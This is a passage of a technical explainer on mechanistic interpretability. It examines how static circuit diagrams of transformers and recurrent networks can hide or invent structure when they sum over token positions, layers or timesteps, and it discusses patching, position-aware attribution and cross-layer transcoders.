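# Whether static circuit diagrams of neural networks misrepresent computation spread across layers or time

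## What a circuit diagram shows and what it adds together

A circuit diagram of a neural network shows the parts of the network that carry out one behaviour and the connections between them. These diagrams come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that uses a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to work out what algorithm the network runs. Training produces millions or billions of numbers with no explanation of them, so a diagram with a few dozen labelled boxes is very useful. Most of these diagrams are static, meaning that each component and connection appears only once, although the network uses the same component again at every word of its input and may use it differently from one input to the next. The diagram therefore adds together things that happen separately. This is often harmless, but it can make the diagram show connections that the network never uses.

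### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own position. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP layer, a small network of ordinary artificial neurons. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation. Most of the experiments below use GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each.

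The components communicate through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. The sum starts as the embedding. Each component reads from it and adds its output to it, and that output stays there unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that any two layers are therefore directly connected, however many layers lie between them. A head in layer 9 can read the output of a head in layer 2 without layers 3 to 8 relaying it.

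An MLP layer works on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head compares that position's query vector with the key vectors from every position up to and including i, and turns the comparison into weights A_ij that sum to one. It then computes Σ_j A_ij v_j, where v_j is a value vector read from the stream at position j, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads of a layer act independently and that their outputs add up, so treating each head as a separate component requires no approximation.

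### The computation graph and its unrolled form

A network's computation graph has a node for every component and an edge wherever one component reads another's output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define a node's input as the sum of the outputs of all nodes with an edge to it, which in a transformer means all upstream nodes. They count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. This number follows from the architecture. Each of the 144 attention heads has three inputs (query, key and value), while each of the 12 MLP layers and the final output has one. Each of these inputs has an edge from the embedding and from every earlier component.

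That count leaves out token positions. The network runs every head and every MLP layer once per position, so a graph of its computation on a fifteen-token prompt needs fifteen copies of each node and edge. This larger graph, called the unrolled graph, has about 487,000 edges before adding the links that attention creates from one position to another. A recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself at every timestep, also has an unrolled graph, with a copy of the network for each timestep. Computing the unrolled graph node by node reproduces every intermediate value and the model's output exactly.

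Researchers choose what counts as a node. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list this among the decisions made before any experiment. The nodes can be attention heads and MLP layers, or individual neurons, and they can be split by token position or not. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives every head four nodes and so counts more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters. Nodes can also be features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to represent one concept. Researchers usually find features with a sparse dictionary method, which rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list. Attribution graphs show the features active on a single prompt, and they get those features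 from transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for the MLP layers.

A circuit is a small part of the computation graph that supposedly carries out one behaviour. The full graph, with half a million edges, is too large for anyone to read. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they named indirect object identification. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven groups. At the second "John", a few heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. At the last token, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read that record and reduce the attention that the name mover heads would otherwise give to "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

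Their diagram, which they worked out by hand, keeps at least the few token positions that matter for the task. Later automatic methods mostly drop positions.

### Cutting a circuit out of the graph

The basic tool is ablation, which means replacing the contribution of a component or an edge with some other value and checking whether the behaviour gets worse. Wang and colleagues found that replacing it with zero, the obvious choice, gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant background. They instead used the average over sentences of the same form with unrelated names.

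Activation patching replaces an activation with one saved from a run on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and checks whether the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". The patch changes little besides the landmark, whereas zeroing the same activation would disrupt everything the component contributes, including any part it plays in registering that the sentence is English. However, the patch does not reveal components that behave identically for both landmarks, and the finding covers only the kind of prompt in the experiment.

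The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose a component needs both A and B to work. Copying a corrupted value of either one into a clean run breaks the behaviour, so the researcher finds both. Copying the clean value of A into a corrupted run restores nothing, because B is still corrupted, so A looks irrelevant. If either A or B is enough on its own, patching clean values into a corrupted run finds both, while patching corrupted values into a clean run finds neither.

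Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which works backwards from the output to the input. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one by one, replacing the edge's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt and measuring how much further the output distribution moves from the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. In one test case, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified.

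Testing edges one at a time gets expensive in a large model. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, presented as a cheaper route, estimates what each of those experiments would have shown:

effect of edge (u,v) ≈ (z*_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v M

The edge runs from component u to component v. M is a number that measures the behaviour, for instance the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The effect on the left is the change in M that patching the edge would cause. On the right, z_u is the output vector of u on the original prompt and z*_u is its output on the counterfactual prompt. The method computes the gradient ∇_v M on the original prompt. The gradient has one entry for each dimension of v's input, which gives the rate at which M rises with a small increase in that dimension. The raised T marks a transpose,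 which means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added up. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute everything the formula needs for all edges.

The estimate is a linear extrapolation, but networks are nonlinear, so it can be wrong. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between estimated and real patching effects (R² = 0.27). Hanna and colleagues explain that an edge can look unimportant because M is flat at the original activation, which makes the gradient close to zero, even if a full-sized change would move M a great deal. On a subject–verb agreement task, the plain method selected circuits of 100 and 200 edges, but nothing was left of them after Hanna and colleagues removed the nodes with no inputs. Their own variant averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts.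 In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) benchmarked circuit-finding methods and nonetheless found attribution methods among the best available, along with methods that learn which edges to mask.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that the formula also requires u and v to be at the same token position. A prompt of fifteen tokens therefore gives fifteen scores for one edge. A static diagram that draws the edge once needs a single score, so researchers usually add the fifteen together.

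When the quantity of interest is a vector, such as the next state of a recurrent network, the Jacobian takes the place of the gradient. It is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in each input affects each output. Gradients and Jacobians describe a network at one state. The weights are fixed after training, but these derivatives vary with the prompt, the position and the timestep, so anyone putting a single value on an edge of a static diagram must choose one state or average over several.

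Once they have a candidate circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. Behavioural faithfulness is how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's output. Mueller and colleagues write it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the metric with only the circuit C intact, m(N) the metric for the whole network and m(∅) the metric with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and a score of 1 that it matches the full model. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that hold 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of performance. The circuit of Wang and colleagues reached 87% on a closely related measure, though *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small changes of method can shift such scores considerably.

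### Four simplifications

Since the unrolled graph is exact, the problems with a static diagram must come from information lost in summarising that graph. Four simplifications cause most of this loss.

Summing over positions gives an edge one score, or one decision to keep or delete it, for the entire prompt. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call this standard practice and follow it in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Researchers do this partly because position-by-position scores do not line up across a dataset. Prompts differ in length, and the seventh token of one sentence has no particular relation to the seventh token of another.

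A diagram that merges layers uses a single node for something the network computes at several depths. This happens mainly in diagrams of features, where near-copies of one feature can recur from layer to layer and a single box is easier to read than many.

Most definitions of an edge's importance average over prompts. Sun, for example, defines an edge's score as the expected change in the performance metric, over all prompts of the task, when that edge is ablated. The score therefore depends on which prompts count as part of the task. Sun computed separate scores for 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2B, sorted by the number of digits in each operand. The kinds fell into roughly five families, with problems whose first number is longer separate from those whose second number is longer, so a single diagram of addition would blend different sets of edge scores.

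Diagrams of recurrent networks can fold timesteps together. The same weights act at every step, so the natural drawing shows each unit once, with arrows that loop back. The unrolled graph has no loops, because every recurrent arrow runs from one timestep to the next.

### A path that carries nothing

A diagram can be right about every edge and still misrepresent the computation as a whole. Suppose a network has components A, B and C, and its task has two prompts. On the first prompt, A drives B, B contributes directly to the output, and C does not respond to B. On the second prompt, B takes its value from the input and does not respond to A, while B drives C, and C produces the output.

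A researcher tests the edges on both prompts. Deleting the edge from A to B spoils the output on the first prompt, and deleting the edge from B to C spoils it on the second, so both edges stay. Changing A has no effect on C on either prompt, but the finished diagram shows a path from A through B to C, and a reader will naturally conclude that A influences C.

The diagram passes the usual checks. The model still answers both prompts correctly with everything outside the circuit ablated, so behavioural faithfulness is perfect, and neither edge is superfluous. But the diagram lacks mechanistic faithfulness, which is the extent to which the steps in an explanation are the steps the model takes. To expose the error, a researcher has to test the path by changing A's output, letting the change affect C only through B, and looking for an effect. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced,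 restricts a patch to a chosen route in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that ordinary patching of whole components cannot distinguish a signal that passes through an intermediary from one that arrives directly.

The same thing can happen when a diagram combines edges from different token positions or timesteps. If A drives B at one token position and B drives C at another, and no attention head carries the relevant information between them, the combined diagram still shows a path from A to C that no signal follows. The problem is clearest with timesteps. If A drives B only at step 5 and B drives C only at step 2, a signal would have to travel backwards in time to follow the drawn path.

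### Kinds of error

The empty path from A to C is an example of spurious structure, which is anything in a diagram (a node, an edge, a path, a difference from another diagram) that corresponds to nothing in the network's computation. Single edges can also be spurious. If an edge matters at only one token position, a diagram that leaves out token positions shows it as though it mattered at all of them.

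Diagrams also leave out real steps. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one would measure full behavioural faithfulness but miss half of the mechanism. They found similar redundancy in the model they studied. When they knocked out all the name mover heads at once, performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads that had been idle took over the copying. To look for other omissions, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the damage. Random removals gave similar results in both, but a search for sets of heads that would make the results differ found some for which the gap came to 87% of the model's original score. The diagram was therefore still missing something, which they could not describe in words.

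A third error is to merge two roles into one node. Induction heads are a standard example of a component with a known job. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they help to predict B after the next A. In the name-completion circuit, the same kind of head instead supplies a pointer to the place where "John" first occurred. A box labelled "induction head" would cover both jobs but describe only the first. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite tracing work by Franco and colleagues in which a name mover head keeps its general role across sentence templates while the signals inside it change entirely.

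Finally, two diagrams can differeven when the computations behind them are the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one task, copying a token from earlier in the prompt, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked distinct, but edges found only in the circuit for one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. They did not test token positions or features inside a component, so the computations could still differ at that level. The number of parts two circuits share is also a weak guide to how similar their computations are. Hanna and colleagues found a moderate node overlap of 0.58 between a circuit for naming a capital's country and one for naming a thing's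 category. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

### The case for static diagrams

Static diagrams are still useful. A person can hold a circuit of 26 heads in mind, dispute it and correct it, which nobody can do with an unrolled graph of half a million edges. Pooling also helps statistically, because an edge that matters across a thousand sentences is less likely to be an accident of wording than an edge from one sentence. Some circuits also carry over to material they weren't fitted to. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit for completing year ranges also served for price ranges and ascending lists of numbers.

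Static diagrams also often predict the results of interventions, which is the best evidence in their favour. From their circuit, Wang and colleagues conjectured that the heads that detect the repeated name pass on mainly its position. They replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the positions were altered, and this did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not the position did less than 8% as much. The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail: if it finds the answer by discarding the name that occurs twice, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. When they inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences and 0.4% when the remark repeated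 "John" instead.

Wang and colleagues are modest about that success, conceding that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. On these sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that did not appear in any of the sentences the researchers had used to draw the diagram.

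## Using one graph for every token position

Researchers who traced circuits by hand kept track of token positions because the mechanisms they found depended on position. For the name-completion circuit, Wang and colleagues used five single-token roles that all their sentence templates share: the indirect object ("Mary"), the first mention of the subject ("John"), the token after it, the second mention of the subject, and the final token.

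Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had an easier case when they manually studied how GPT-2 small completes year ranges, a task known as greater-than. They generated all the prompts from one template with a fixed number of tokens, so the seventh token always had the same role.

### Why automatic methods drop positions

In these manual studies, the researchers connected two heads if one attended strongly to the position where the other head had acted. Haklay and colleagues object that this doesn't scale to larger models, that it leaves room for human bias, and that strong attention doesn't prove an effect on the output. Automatic methods avoid all three problems by measuring or estimating the effect of every edge on the output, but most discard information about token positions.

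Edge attribution patching starts with a score for each token position, so a lack of information isn't the reason for using one graph for every position. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that the corrupted prompt must have as many tokens as the clean one, so that each activation has a counterpart at the same position.

Using a single score per edge across all token positions avoids aligning prompts of different lengths and keeps the graph small. For GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, the graph has 32,491 edges without positions, compared with about 593,000 on average with separate positions and links between them.

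A single score summarizes an edge fairly if the edge has the same function at every token position. This might be true of an edge into a head that always attends to the previous token, and summing its scores across positions would then reduce noise with no downside. The sum is misleading when the edge's function varies by position.

### Cancellation and overestimation

Suppose that patching an edge would raise the metric M by 100 units at the second "John" and lower it by 95 at the final token. The edge's total score is then 5. Another edge that scores 3 at each of the two positions gets a total of 6 and ranks higher, although its effects are much smaller. Haklay and colleagues call this cancellation, and it makes a search miss edges that matter.

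If the linear approximation holds, the total of 5 is the effect of patching the edge at both positions at once. That is the right quantity for a method that can only keep the edge everywhere or delete it everywhere, but it doesn't show the large effect the edge has at each position.

The second error, overestimation, can occur even when an edge's scores all have the same sign. An edge that scores 8 at each of five positions has a total of 40, so it outranks an edge that scores 30 at one position and 0 at the others. A circuit with room for only one of them will include the first, so circuits can fill up with edges that have only a small effect at each position.

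Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task by comparing rankings of the edges. Their reference ranking sums absolute scores over positions and prompts, so scores cannot cancel. To measure cancellation, they compared it with a ranking that sums signed scores over positions before taking absolute values. To measure overestimation, they compared it with a ranking that uses only the largest absolute score in each prompt. As a control, they measured how much a ranking changes when only the sample of prompts varies. The table shows the share of top-ranked edges that differed.

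| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Without positions, the top 1% is about 325 edges, so either error would replace roughly 55 of them. The edges also change order. At the top 1%, the rank correlation between the two methods is 0.76 for cancellation and 0.77 for overestimation, compared with more than 0.98 for the controls.

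The cancellation figure is the more convincing of the two, because signed scores can cancel when summed across positions and hide a large effect, as Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn. The overestimation figure shows that totals and maxima select different edges, but neither method is correct by definition. An edge with a modest effect at twelve positions may well matter more to the output than an edge with a larger effect at one. The scores are also gradient estimates, so the table compares one set of estimates with another, and it covers only one task in one small model.

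### Scoring edges between positions

To find out whether positions improve a circuit, Haklay and colleagues needed to score every edge in the larger graph. Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), applies the ordinary formula to two components at the same position, but keeps a separate score for each position instead of adding the scores up. Its treatment of attention is new.

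The output of one head at position t is

z_t = W_O Σ_j A_tj v_j, with A_t = softmax(q_t·k_1/√d, …, q_t·k_t/√d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors q and k, W_O is the head's final linear map, and the softmax turns the query–key products into the attention weights A_tj.

For every position j up to and including t, PEAP adds three edges from j to the head at t. It scores each one by working out what the head would have produced with a single ingredient taken from the counterfactual prompt (marked with an asterisk):

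- For the value edge, it replaces v_j with v*_j and leaves the attention weights alone. The output changes by A_tj W_O (v*_j − v_j).
- For the key edge, it replaces k_j with k*_j and recomputes the softmax.
- For the query edge, it replaces q_t with q*_t, but only in the product with k_j, and recomputes the softmax.

An example with two tokens shows how value and key edges differ. Suppose the tokens' query–key products, after division by √d, are 2 and 0, which gives attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the counterfactual key lowers the first product to 0, both weights become 0.5. The head then passes on less of the first token's value and more of the second's. A value edge would not capture this change, because neither value has changed. In the name-completion task, the value edge from "Mary" to the last token covers the name that the head copies, while key and query edges cover what makes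 the head attend to "Mary". Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they leave out these key and query effects.

Each replacement gives a new output z*_t for the head. PEAP then makes the usual linear estimate, with the gradient taken at the head's output:

effect ≈ (z*_t − z_t)ᵀ ∇_{z_t} M

The method recomputes the softmax, so it handles the nonlinear step inside the head exactly. It uses a linear approximation only from the head's output to the end of the network.

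In the last step, PEAP builds a circuit from the scores with a greedy procedure that Haklay and colleagues adapted from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov. Simply taking the highest-scoring edges in the whole graph would often leave fragments with no connection to the input or the output. The procedure starts with only the output node at the final position. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit, along with that edge's source node if it is missing. Once the circuit has a chosen number of edges, the procedure removes every node that has no path from an input embedding. A high-scoring edge far from the output can therefore enter only after the procedure has added a path from it to the output, and a low-scoring edge on that path can delay it or keep it out.

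The links between positions also remove one source of empty paths, because a path can now cross from one token to another only along an attention edge. Averaging over prompts can still produce empty paths.

### Circuit size and faithfulness

Haklay and colleagues tested PEAP on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. For each task, they used 500 prompts to find the circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. They measured soft faithfulness, which is the circuit's score on the metric divided by the full model's, and hard faithfulness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same most probable next token. They consider hard faithfulness closer to actual behaviour. A circuit could, for example, keep the right gap between "Mary" and "John" but rank a third word above both.

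The results are curves of faithfulness against circuit size, with no summary figure for how much smaller the position-aware circuits are. On the greater-than task, the curves for GPT-2 small cover circuits from about 32 edges to about 131,000. Position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of circuits that use one graph for every position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Llama-3-8B was excluded from this task because it splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, and its accuracy on the prompts was 0%.

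The researchers tested GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B on the name-completion task. When the indirect object came first, GPT-2 small answered 92.5% of the prompts correctly and Llama-3-8B 71.7%, and the researchers kept only the prompts answered correctly. The graph for Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million edges. In both models, the position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than the position-free ones.

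The third task came from Winobias, a benchmark for gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. A typical prompt is "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", with an added phrase asking whom "she" refers to. Llama-3-8B chose the stereotyped answer, "nurse", on 64.8% of such prompts and the right answer on 34.5%. The researchers searched a graph of about 33.8 million edges for the circuit behind the stereotyped answers. The position-aware circuits again did better for their size.

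Part of this advantage comes from PEAP's freedom to choose edges separately at each position. A position-free circuit must include an edge at every position or at none, so including an edge that matters at only one of fifteen positions adds fourteen unneeded copies. PEAP can omit those copies. The resulting circuit shows more accurately where the computation happens, but its diagram isn't necessarily simpler. A static diagram with 100 edges may be easier to read than a position-aware one with 500, even if the static diagram represents 1,500 edges in the unrolled graph.

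Unexpectedly, fairly small Winobias circuits often gave the correct answer on prompts where the full model gives the stereotyped one. The circuits switched to the stereotyped answer as the researchers added edges, and this reversal was more pronounced when the researchers treated token positions separately. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components push towards both answers at once, but they didn't investigate which ones.

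They conclude that ignoring positions makes no sense in practice. They also argue from theory, citing a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can solve more problems if they generate intermediate tokens before answering. That result has little bearing on whether an edge plays different roles at two positions of a fixed prompt, so the case for distinguishing positions rests on the experiments.

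### Grouping tokens by role

PEAP still has to average scores over prompts, which is straightforward only when all the prompts come from one template, as in the greater-than task. For other data, Haklay and colleagues introduce schemas, which divide each prompt into a fixed sequence of spans. A span is a run of neighbouring tokens with the same role. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject span could be "war", and in another prompt it could be "Black Plague". Both prompts then have the same number of spans, despite having different numbers of tokens.

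The method computes scores for individual tokens first and combines them afterwards. If e is an edge between two spans (or inside one), its score is

g_S(e) = (1/|D|) Σ_x Σ_e′ g_x(e′)

The inner sum runs over all token-level edges e′ in prompt x that belong to e, and the outer sum averages over the prompts in the dataset D. PEAP builds its circuit from these span-level scores. To test the circuit on a prompt, the researchers replace each span-level edge with all the token-level edges it represents.

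Because the inner sum adds scores within each span, positive and negative scores can still cancel there, and many small effects can still outweigh a large one. How much a schema helps therefore depends on where its span boundaries fall.

A badly placed boundary between spans can affect a circuit's faithfulness. In the greater-than task, the answer depends on the last two digits of the starting year, so it makes sense that the human schema separates them from the first two. A language model that saw only the text wrote a schema that put all four digits in one span. The resulting circuits were less faithful at small sizes but more faithful than the others at larger ones.

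Word order causes a similar problem. A schema requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt, but "Mary" comes before "John" in only half of the name-completion data. Haklay and colleagues had to split the data by name order and find a circuit for each half. A single schema could have covered both halves by putting the two names in one span, but that span would have mixed the name the model should copy with the name it should avoid.

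Writing a schema by hand requires time and some idea of how the model solves the task, so the researchers automated the work with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it three groups of five example prompts, had it propose a schema for each group, and asked it to merge the three proposals. If it could not apply the merged schema to at least 80% of the examples, it had to start again. Claude then applied the accepted schema to every prompt in the dataset. A program checked that the spans were in the right order and that every token belonged to exactly one span, and prompts that failed were removed.

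In a second version, Claude also received a hint about the model under study. The researchers multiplied each token's embedding by the gradient of the metric with respect to that embedding, and used the size of the result to measure the token's importance. They then applied a softmax over the prompt and marked every token whose share exceeded 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. They instructed Claude to give a token its own span if it was marked in many examples. With this hint, Claude separated the last two digits of the starting year, as the human schema does.

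The hint generally improved the circuits, bringing them close to those from human schemas on most tasks. On name completion in Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas did slightly better than the human one in the main comparison. Haklay and colleagues suspect that the human schema, which comes from work on GPT-2 small, doesn't quite suit the larger model. A schema has to fit the model as well as the text, so it is hard to know in advance whether one is good.

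The automatic procedure was also less reliable than its best results suggest. Claude's applications of the schema passed the checks on 92.4% to 100% of prompts, and 81.5% to 100% of its span labels agreed with a human's. But the researchers used the run with the most valid prompts out of three, and in one of the other runs only 48.1% were valid. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not meet the required standard. The prompts for these tasks also came from a modest number of templates. Ordinary text has no fixed sequence of roles, so it's unclear what a schema for it would look like.

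### Other circuits with positions

Haklay and colleagues cite earlier automatic methods that also kept positions. Kramár and colleagues scored individual components at each position, and Marks and colleagues included positions in circuits made of features, but both groups used positions only with prompts from rigid templates. Ge and colleagues also tracked positions, but evaluated their circuits on only a few examples.

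In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used edge attribution patching without summing over positions. They studied a 370-million-parameter version of Mamba, a language model that passes a state from token to token instead of using attention. On the name-completion task, they found that layer 39 takes in each name one token late, because an operation at the start of the layer shifts it forward by one position. When they used the better of their methods to replace the layer's input at the token after a name with an average taken from another name, the model switched to the new answer more than 95% of the time. An arrow into layer 39 that doesn't specify token positions would not show this delay.

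Their work also shows that keeping positions doesn't remove every doubtful edge. The position-aware search kept connections from layer 39 at many tokens. When the researchers deleted all of these except those at the final token, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%. They conclude that either most of the deleted connections were spurious or backup mechanisms took over. It could help to follow Syed and colleagues' recommendation, which is to select edges by attribution first and then test the remaining ones with ACDC's real patching experiments.

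In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) applied PEAP to models with 7 to 27 billion parameters to study how language models grade text, which often requires comparing two separate passages. For links between positions, they scored only value vectors, weighted by the attention pattern, and gave keys and queries no separate cross-position edges.

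They also had to keep scores from canceling across prompt pairs. The clean prompt deserved the higher rating in half of the pairs and the corrupted prompt did in the other half, so an edge that supports high ratings would get positive scores from one half and negative scores from the other. They multiplied each pair's scores by +1 or −1 to make the directions agree.

To test a circuit, they started from a run on the corrupted prompt, restored the best edges at their exact positions, and measured how much of the original rating came back. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 edges or fewer restored nearly all of it, even though one of these graphs has about 1.46 million candidate edges. In two of the other four cases, both with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, almost nothing came back. A baseline of random edges restored close to nothing in every case. These results show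 that PEAP finds edges that matter, but not how much the positions contributed.

Feldhus and colleagues then asked whether different grading tasks use the same circuit. The prompts for judging grammar and for rating a customer review have no positions in common, so for this comparison the researchers ignored position and counted shared components and edges. On the 12-billion-parameter model, any two tasks shared about half or more of their components.

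## Features repeated across layers and the transcoders that merge them

Merging across layers is mainly an issue for diagrams made of features, since an attention head or an MLP layer sits at a single depth. Researchers who search each layer separately tend to find the same concept many times. For example, they may find a feature for "Copenhagen" at one layer and features that respond to nearly the same text at the layers that follow. In a diagram with a box for each, these features form a long chain. The chain could be a series of distinct steps or a single result that several layers produce together or keep rewriting.

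*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypothetical network to show how much repetition can inflate a diagram. Two features are present by layer L. The MLP layers at L+2 and L+3 combine them, say with a logical "and", into a third feature, and all three persist to layer L+4. A layer-by-layer search finds 13 features, counting five copies of each of the first two and three of the third. Most of the arrows between them show only that a feature causes itself one layer later. Merging the copies would reduce the diagram to three nodes.

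### Why the same feature appears at many layers

Some features repeat across layers because each layer's output stays in the residual stream, so a method that looks for features there can find the same one at every later layer.

Networks also write the same information more than once. In GPT-2 and several other model families, the residual stream vector grows roughly exponentially in length from layer to layer. Before a component reads the stream, a normalisation step divides the vector by its size, so a contribution of fixed size is scaled down more in later layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) observed this growth in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. They argue that a model has to keep amplifying any information it will need later, and that this produces features with the same function in many layers.

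The third reason is cross-layer superposition. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these neurons may be in different layers. Leaving out attention and normalisation, two consecutive MLP layers m₁ and m₂ add this to a stream vector x:

m₁(x) + m₂(x + m₁(x))

If the second layer would produce almost the same output without the first layer's contribution, the sum of their outputs is close to m₁(x) + m₂(x). One wide MLP layer containing both sets of neurons would compute that same sum, so the two layers act in parallel even though they run in sequence. This is plausible whenever a model has more layers than a task has steps.

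In a multi-step computation, the second layer needs the first layer's output. Suppose one layer derives "Denmark" from "Copenhagen" and the next derives the Danish currency from "Denmark". If the first layer's output, m₁(x), is removed from the second layer's input, the second layer can't compute the currency. A diagram should show these steps as two nodes, whereas a single node would be more accurate for layers that act in parallel.

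Lindsey and colleagues found features that build up gradually over several layers. Cross-layer superposition would predict this, but they point out that the same pattern could arise if one layer produces a feature and the next amplifies it. They think circuit analysis would be the best way to tell the two cases apart, which is hard to do from activations alone.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

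A sparse autoencoder, the most common sparse dictionary method, reconstructs the vector it reads. A transcoder instead reads an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. It therefore replaces the layer's computation, so researchers can trace how one feature contributes to another without working through the original neurons.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) handles one MLP layer. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

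a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,ℓ a_ℓ

where x_ℓ is the input at layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the feature activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

PLT features only have to account for what an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Information that stays in the stream needs no new feature, so when a concept reappears in one PLT after another, the MLP layers are probably writing it again. If so, the chain of repeated features reflects real activity, and the important question is whether the later layers depend on the earlier ones.

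In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature still reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The encoder is the same as before, but the prediction for layer ℓ now adds up contributions from all layers k up to ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a_k

A feature at layer 1 of a 17-layer cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has 17 decoder vectors, one for each layer whose MLP output it can help predict. If several layers write "Copenhagen" to the residual stream, one early feature can account for all of their contributions.

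Training minimises the sum of two terms:

reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

sparsity penalty = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖w_ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i)

Here y_ℓ is the true MLP output, and w_ℓ,i is all the decoder vectors of feature i at layer ℓ joined into one vector. The constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty. Since tanh never exceeds 1, a feature with a large activation incurs about the same penalty however many layers it writes to.

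Suppose nine layers each need a decoder vector of length 1, and c times the activation is 1. Nine separate features would have a total sparsity penalty of 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.9. One feature that writes to all nine layers has a joined decoder vector of length 3 and a penalty of tanh(3), or about 1.0. The reduction is the same whether the nine layers act in parallel or each depends on the one before. The next section describes evidence that CLTs can skip real steps as a result.

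The extra decoders make CLTs computationally demanding. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, for a model with n layers, a CLT has about n/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of PLTs with the same number of features. Groups outside large companies can still train them. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion parameters, in 17 hours on eight GPUs.

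### From a replacement model to a graph
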